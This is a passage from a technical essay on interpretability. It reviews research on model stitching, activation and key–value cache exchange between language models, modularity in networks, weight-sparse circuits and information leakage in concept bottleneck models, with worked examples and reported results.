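where Cov is the covariance and the norm is the Frobenius norm.

Suppose one network's activation is a single number with variance 1, and another's is the same number followed by 99 coordinates of independent noise, each with variance 1. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1 \times \sqrt{100}$, so CKA is 0.1. But a stitching map can discard the noise and pass the original number to the first network's later layers with no penalty. Bansal and colleagues make the same argument with 1,000 useless coordinates. In one of their comparisons, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across layers while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

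CKA also gives the same score in both directions, whereas stitching can work in only one. Bansal and colleagues found that layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. Stitching has the disadvantage that its result depends on the task.

Geometric similarity can still give some information about how useful one network's activations are to another. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on a stitched model's error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA.

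### Shared anchors instead of a trained map

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, found a way to do without the trained map. They observed that retraining a network often changes its activations by little more than a rotation and a rescaling, which preserve angles. They therefore chose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and described every other input by the cosine of the angle between its activation and each anchor's:

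$$r_x = \bigl(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}), \dots, \cos(e_x, e_{a_n})\bigr).$$

For example, if the anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input with activation (0.6, 0.8) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with them, so its description is (0.6, 0.8). In a second network that rotates every activation by 90 degrees, the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input becomes (−0.8, 0.6), but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8.

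Moschella and colleagues tested this on about 20,000 words in two separately trained sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. When they described each vector using 300 anchor words, the similarity rose to 0.86.

A receiver can work with a new sender without further training, but only if it has already learned to take these descriptions as input and both networks have matching anchors. The anchors act as a convention that the researcher sets up in advance.

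### When the map supplies the meaning

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that networks can be stitched together even if they represent very different information. In one test, the sender recognised colours and the receiver recognised handwritten digits in greyscale. They trained and tested the map between the two networks on plain coloured images, with each colour assigned to a digit. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tried, although the images contained no digits. The receiver alone scored 99% on real digits.

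They then replaced the sender with noise. For each class, they chose a random vector and made many noisy copies of it. They mapped these copies to the later layers of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The stitch gave 97–100% accuracy at four of six layers and failed at the two earliest. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 76%.

A small example shows how a linear map can do this. Suppose the sender produces (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for green, while the receiver's later layers answer "zero" to (3, 1) and "one" to (1, 4). The matrix

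$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns red into "zero" and green into "one", and swapping its columns does the opposite. Such a matrix exists for any number of classes if the centres of the sender's clusters are linearly independent. The researcher's labels decide which colour goes with which digit, much as a convention does in Lewis's signalling game. Smith and colleagues think that their stitches worked largely because the sender's classes formed well-separated clusters, and accuracy did fall when they made the noise clusters overlap.

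The control with an untrained network doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained network probably doesn't separate the classes well. A successful stitch therefore shows that the sender distinguishes the classes and that the receiver's later layers can respond to that distinction, but the two networks may still recognise the classes by different features.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) stitched networks to themselves, a test in which each layer should match itself best. With maps trained on the task, only 64% of layers did so in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. The maps often produced vectors that a detector could separate perfectly from the receiver's usual activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can exploit dormant pathways in a similar way.

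The alternative, direct matching, fits the map without using the task. It brings the sender's activation for each input as close as possible to the activation the receiver would normally get for that input. With direct matching, every layer matched itself best.

### A stricter test

Direct matching doesn't answer the objection about different features. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a sender on images in which coloured pixels revealed the class, and stitched it to a receiver trained on ordinary images. Standard stitching, including direct matching, showed high similarity in the deep layers.

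One proposed test varies the image features that the sender ignores. For each training image, researchers start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation is almost the same as for the image. They train the map to make the stitched network respond to these synthetic images as the complete receiving network does, then test it on ordinary images. If the sender detects only colour, a synthetic image may have the right colour but no recognisable shape. A receiver that relies on shape will respond to it differently than to the original, so the map learns the wrong responses and fails on ordinary images.

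In this test, the similarity between the pixel-reading sender and the ordinary receiver quickly fell to chance. Similarity declined less when the two networks differed only in their starting weights. This is a good reply to Smith and colleagues because it separates cases that ordinary stitching doesn't distinguish. But Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks really are.

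*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead requires a working map in each direction. This detects when the sender has more or less information about the task than the receiver. It might not distinguish colour from shape when both predict the label perfectly, and Smith and colleagues found that some of their stitches between colour and digit networks worked in both directions.

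### Passing activations between language models

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, had language models exchange activations instead of text. They ran model A on its prompt up to a chosen layer and took the last token's activation $a$. They then paused model B's run at a chosen layer and replaced its last token's activation $b$ with $a$, $a + b$, or the average of $a$ and $b$. B then computed its remaining layers and wrote an answer. Unlike a verbaliser, B was not trained to read activations.

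In one task, A read "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and B had to say which country Alice was in. In another, A read news about several companies and B had to choose one to invest in. A and B were copies of the same Llama model, with either 3 or 8 billion parameters. Replacing $b$ with $a$ worked best, and the table shows the percentage of right answers.

| What B received | Country, 3B | Country, 8B | Investment, 3B | Investment, 8B |
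|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from A | 0 | 2 | 38.6 | 54.3 |
| A text message from A | 69 | 77 | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| A's activation | 78 | 83 | 90 | 95.7 |
| A's whole prompt | 84 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

A single vector can evidently carry the fact B needs. But the exchange took place at layer 26, and the smaller model has only 28 layers, so the vector may already have been close to an answer. Because A and B were identical, the exchange is activation patching between two prompts and doesn't show that one network can use a vector from a different network.

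Ramesh and Li also paired the 3B model, as A, with the 8B model, as B, and gave both the same questions, from seven sets of 100. Replacing B's activation gave better results than B alone on all seven sets. It also did better than a debate, in which the models read and revised each other's answers, on five sets, equally well on one and worse on school mathematics (64% against 75%). The largest relative gain over debate was 27%, from 37% to 47% on formal logic.

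Exchanging activations used less than a quarter of the compute of exchanging text. A must run 100 times to write a 100-token message, and B must then process 100 extra tokens, but A can send an activation by running once, only up to the chosen layer.

These gains are puzzling because the coordinates of separately trained models have no obvious reason to correspond. A's activations have 3,072 numbers and B's have 4,096, and Ramesh and Li overwrote the last 3,072 numbers of B's activation with A's. A linear map fitted on ordinary sentences improved the results on four sets and worsened them on three. Ramesh and Li suggest that the replacement does little harm because it affects only one token, or that the models have learned similar spaces. The first suggestion doesn't explain why the replacement helps. Since B already had the question, the replacement might help for reasons unrelated to the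 information in A's activation. Using A's activation from an unrelated question would test this.

### A close translation that didn't help

Zhang and Xin ran that kind of control on two smaller models in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026). They fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of the receiver, Pythia-410M. The translated activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the receiver's own, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. They then inserted the translated activations into the receiver as it answered 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning.

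| Activations at the receiver's layer 16 | Responses containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small amount of the translation | 9.3% |
| The translation | 0.3% |
| The translation, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| The translation from a different question | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0% |

The small improvement in the second row could easily be chance. Reinserting the receiver's own activations by the same procedure left its accuracy unchanged, so the procedure did no damage. The translated vectors were much shorter than the receiver's own (a length of about 0.85, compared with about 69), but rescaling barely helped, so the remaining problem was mostly their direction.

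Even with a cosine of 0.97, the part of the translated vector at right angles to the correct one has $\sqrt{1 - 0.97^2} \approx 24\%$ of the translated vector's length. The map also left about 12% of the variance unexplained. A small part of an activation can have a large effect on a model's answers, as the word-aligned part does, so an error of this size could easily remove information the receiving model depends on.

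The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a translated message can convey something new. The receiver already had the whole prompt, and it rarely answered correctly even without interference. Text from the smaller model didn't help either (8.3%).

### Resemblance and intelligibility

The two studies' findings are compatible. Zhang and Xin replaced activations throughout the prompt, while Ramesh and Li replaced only those of the last token and kept B's own processing of the earlier tokens. Ramesh and Li's clearest successes also involved identical models.

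Together with the stitching experiments, these results suggest that resemblance to the receiver's own activations is neither sufficient nor necessary for the receiver to use a message. The Pythia translations closely resembled those activations but could not replace them. Smith and colleagues' random vectors had no special resemblance to them, but a map trained on the task made the vectors usable.

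The best way to fit a map therefore depends on its purpose. Zhang and Xin conclude that useful communication probably requires training the map for what the receiver does with the message, not only for similarity. Balogh and Jelasity warn against this kind of training because the map can learn to exploit the receiver. This risk makes the training a poor way to measure what two networks already share, but it matters less when the only goal is for the message to work.

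A more decisive experiment would repeat the country task with two different models and a fitted map. Only A would receive the landmark, so B could do well only by using A's message. Giving B the activation for a different landmark should change B's answer to that landmark's country.

### Exchanging key–value caches

Several recent methods pass on more than one vector. As a language model processes a text, it stores the keys and values from each layer in a key–value cache so that later tokens can attend to them. If a receiver gets another model's cache, its attention heads can look up information from a text it has not processed itself.

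*Think Before You Speak* (2026) inserts one model's cache into another without training a transformation between them. This requires caches of the same shape. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both have 36 layers with 8 key–value heads of 128 dimensions, so each token contributes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers. Even when the shapes are the same, the receiver's queries may not match the right keys. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of one model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a learned transformation.

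*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) uses a neural network to convert the sender's cache and merge it with the receiver's. Average accuracy was 6.4–14.2% higher than for the individual models. Compared with exchanging text, accuracy was about 3.1–5.4% higher and answers came 2.5 times as fast on average. These results are better evidence of useful communication between different models than a high cosine similarity. As with stitching, however, the converting network may contribute part of the gain, and a comparison with the individual models can't separate its contribution from the sender's.

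## Does dividing a network into modules make its messages easier to read?

Two separate networks have an obvious boundary between them. Inside a single network, a researcher has to choose where one part ends and the next begins, and some choices may give more readable messages than others. One proposal is to look for modules, groups of units that do most of their work without exchanging much with the rest. The argument for it goes like this:

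1. If two modules exchange little, a researcher can study each one separately and treat whatever arrives from the other as an input.
2. Trained networks contain such modules, or training can produce them.
3. To explain how the modules work together, the researcher then only has to read what crosses between them.

For the last step, the boundary must be narrow, a person must be able to recognise what the signals crossing it mean, and the receiver must not use those signals for anything else.

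### Measures that disagree

Some researchers measure modularity by clustering the weights to find groups of units that connect mostly to each other. Others measure the mutual information between the activations of different groups. Ablation shows whether removing a group harms one task but leaves others intact.

These measures can disagree in a tiny network. Suppose units A and B hold independent random bits, and unit C outputs 1 when the two bits differ. Flipping A's bit always changes C's output, but knowing A's bit alone doesn't help predict that output, so their mutual information is zero. If a fourth unit, D, copies the same input as A, then A and D have one bit of mutual information although they aren't connected.

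Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network to compare structure with function. It had two modules of 100 neurons each, and each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module needs only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other module's digit is odd.

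Each module had all possible internal connections, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections ran between the modules. A standard clustering score, $Q$, is the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance. For this network,

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation by testing how well a module's activations could identify its own digit and the other module's. They scored it as the difference between the two results divided by their sum. By this measure and one based on correlations, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules existed. At $Q = 0.35$, the modules had about 1,800 connections in each direction, for a task that needs one bit of communication, and showed little or no specialisation.

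Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with smaller modules and an ablation measure. Modules specialised less when their digits were correlated or when both modules saw both digits, and specialisation changed during a single run. These are toy networks, but they show that we can't determine what modules do or what passes between them by counting connections.

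### Modules in trained networks

The evidence that ordinary training produces modules is mixed. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided small image classifiers into four clusters and scored the division with the n-cut, which adds up the share of each cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster. Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so on average more than half of a cluster's weight connected it to other clusters. Trained and pruned networks scored lower but were "still rather monolithic". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) compared trained networks with copies whose weights it had shuffled within each layer, and found that the trained networks were often more clusterable. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the clusters in pre-trained models as highly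 enmeshed.

The communities of attention heads that Wang found in GPT-2 small are more encouraging, since one of them contained most of what is needed for copying, though a whole head may be the wrong unit to group.

### Splitting the weights instead of the units

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights themselves, without assuming that heads or neurons are the natural parts. Their method trains several things together:

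1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. Given an activation $x$, piece $c$ reads the number $v_c \cdot x$ and writes that multiple of $u_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns.
2. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token position, from 0 to 1.
3. The method removes unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the model's output. It picks some combinations at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
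4. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces small and discourage pieces that combine several functions.

A correction term accounts for any part of the original weights that the pieces miss.

The combinations in step 3 matter because pieces can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output. The method therefore has to count both as important.

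Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and got about 10,000 active pieces. On average, the model needed 205 of them at any one position. So the model is modular in that each input requires few pieces, even though the pieces aren't divided into fixed groups.

The pieces also divide up attention. In one head, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

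$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\bigl(u_c^\top R\, u'_{c'}\bigr)\,(v'_{c'} \cdot x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over pieces of the query matrix, $c'$ over pieces of the key matrix, and $R$ is the rotation for the distance between the positions. Each term multiplies what a query piece reads, how well the two pieces match, and what a key piece reads. If these are 2, 0.5 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the key piece reads 0, the pair adds nothing, however strongly the query piece responds.

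For example, one query piece in the second layer responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. Two key pieces respond to those words, and without these key pieces the query has nothing to match. The query piece therefore works more like a detector for phrases such as "there is", although a list of the words that activate it would suggest a detector for linking verbs. The match is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

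Another pair of pieces makes positions attend to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that showed it. The heads seem to read mostly different directions from those tokens, though the evidence for this is weak. An analysis that treats one "previous-token head" as the sender would therefore capture only part of the operation.

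The decomposition is still a rough substitute for the model. Using only the pieces judged to have any importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also held up only under a limited search for harmful combinations of pieces, with its divergence from the original output rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but they don't regard this one as complete.

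### Splitting activations into independent subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for variables inside the message. The previous token, for example, can be "the" or "under" but not both, so a network can store all the token's possible values in one small subspace with little interference. The topic varies separately from the previous token, so the network has a reason to store the two in perpendicular subspaces.

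Their method rotates the activations and divides the new coordinates into groups. It chooses the rotation that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n} \min_{m \neq n} \bigl\lVert \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_m^{(s)} \bigr\rVert,$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in subspace $s$. In other words, each activation should have a close neighbour within every subspace.

Suppose there are four activations, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each coordinate is a separate yes-or-no variable. Along either axis, every point has a neighbour with the same value, so the objective is 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each axis mixes the two variables. Along each axis, two of the four points are then 0.71 from their nearest neighbour, and the objective rises to 0.71.

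The objective can also be understood in terms of information. Small distances between neighbours suggest low entropy within each subspace. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropies of the subspaces reduces their total correlation, $\sum_s H(\hat h^{(s)}) - H(\hat h)$, which measures how much they depend on each other. Training starts with small subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information stays above a threshold.

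Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on known circuits in GPT-2 small. They patched one subspace at a time with activations from an input that differed in one respect, such as the previous token or the position of a name. If one subspace holds that variable, patching it should produce most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly across subspaces and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for nearly all of it. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random rotations. But for the identity of the repeated name, it scored 0.50 before adjustment for subspace size, while the alternative scored 0.74.

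A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B used prompts that said Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked which prize he won. The model could repeat "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". Patching one subspace affected only how the model used recalled knowledge, while patching another affected only how it used the prompt. But nobody knows the full circuits behind these answers, and some of the smaller subspaces have no clear interpretation.

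This method looks for subspaces whose activations vary independently across texts, but the components that receive those activations may divide them differently. If the number of dates in every text depended on the number of people, the method would tend to put both numbers in one subspace, even if a receiving component used only one of them. Huang and Hahn propose combining their subspaces with the network's weights to see which components read each subspace.

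### Training networks to be modular

Researchers can also make a network modular by penalising connections between modules during training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports that this caused little loss of accuracy in small networks. Golechha and colleagues found that their penalty produced smaller circuits with less overlap. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) used a related penalty on long connections in networks that learn to make decisions. But *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) found that enforcing clusters reduced accuracy and gave the modules no meaningful roles. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that separating modules doesn't by itself make them specialise. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs instead kept accuracy near its usual level and led groups to respond to particular classes.

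In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead removed nearly all the connections. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they fixed as many units as possible at their average activations while keeping performance high. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

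Some of the messages in these circuits are easy to read. In the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark, one neuron writes to the stream that a token is a quotation mark, and another writes whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first message as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. The whole circuit has nine connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they can also take part in other computations.

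Another circuit detects nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would cause the model to make errors, and they did, even when the researchers restored all the units outside the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. A correct prediction about the full model is better evidence than the circuit's size.

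In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights one at a time, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters, though not for what it contributes. The rule held up on new text for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

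Gao and colleagues estimate that these more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect the approach to produce frontier models. To partly address this, they trained maps between a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the quotation-mark message in the sparse model and used a map to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to write a single quote.

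A small circuit can also give a wrong account of its model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" if it mentioned a woman's name and "is" if it mentioned a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, though a sensible version of the task, which used pronouns, needed only about 10. In other cases, units had different functions in the circuit than in the full model.

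In one test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names, and pruning used only sentences where the names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. They failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time. These failures come from pruning, and Drori doesn't take them as evidence against sparse training. Bushnaq and colleagues try to prevent this kind of failure by removing unneeded pieces in many combinations, since a circuit that works only when everything else is gone would not pass.

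### Messages made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has the strictest interface. One network, the concept encoder, scores a photograph on each of a list of human concepts, such as "black wings". Another, the label predictor, predicts the species from those scores. A person can read this message directly, and can also correct it by changing a wrong score and running the label predictor again.

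The scores can still carry information beyond what their names describe, which is called leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, and the encoder gives 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the label predictor can learn that 0.97 means the second species. Training the two networks together encourages leakage, because it adjusts the encoder to produce differences that help the label predictor.

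*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for a concept score $c_i$ with true value $c_i^*$ and species $y$ as

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(c_i; y) - I(c_i^*; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the example, the true value reveals nothing about the species and the score reveals it completely, so the leakage is 1 even though the concept predictions are perfect.

Such scores describe the message and can be misleading about whether the receiver uses it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found an average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and so doesn't depend on its concepts.

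*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested linear probes on bird photographs. For a standard model, probes identified the species more accurately from continuous scores than from scores rounded to yes or no. The gap was 0.58 percentage points when concept labels were assigned by species and 5.11 when they were assigned by image.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether the label predictor uses such extra information. It replaces each concept's activation with the average for training images that have the same concept label, so the label predictor receives only the named concept. If accuracy drops, the label predictor was relying on something else. A model that learns its concepts without human labels leaked strongly by this test and by a second one that retrained models on shuffled concept labels.

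A label on an interface therefore doesn't determine what information the receiver extracts from it. A verbaliser and its reconstructor could likewise share conventions that give ordinary English meanings human readers wouldn't recognise, and a robot can respond to a plain-language command in ways the words don't specify.

### Closing the leak, or living with it

The most direct fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Both species in the example then get a 1. Another fix is to train the label predictor separately on the true concepts, so that it never learns to use small differences between scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information during training and reports less leakage and better accuracy, even after removing many of the concepts.

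These repairs work best when the concepts are sufficient for the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that they usually aren't, and that some leakage is then worth having. With only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the bird photographs correctly. A hybrid model that also passed 500 unnamed numbers to the label predictor reached 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as accurate as the first model's.

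Some models with leakage barely respond when a person corrects a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga avoided this by also training the label predictor to give the right answer with all the concepts set to their true values. The hybrid then responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species also matched those of the model without leakage, about as many as matched between two versions of that model. Without the additional training, only 2 of the 5 matched.

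This is good evidence that the label predictor uses the named concepts as intended. But it doesn't make the rest of the message readable, and the difference of almost 26 percentage points in accuracy must come from information that the 22 names don't convey. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts extra information about the task if the designer controls it, but considers it always undesirable for one concept's score to hide information about another. Keeping the unnamed numbers separate at least lets a reader see which part of the message the labels don't cover.
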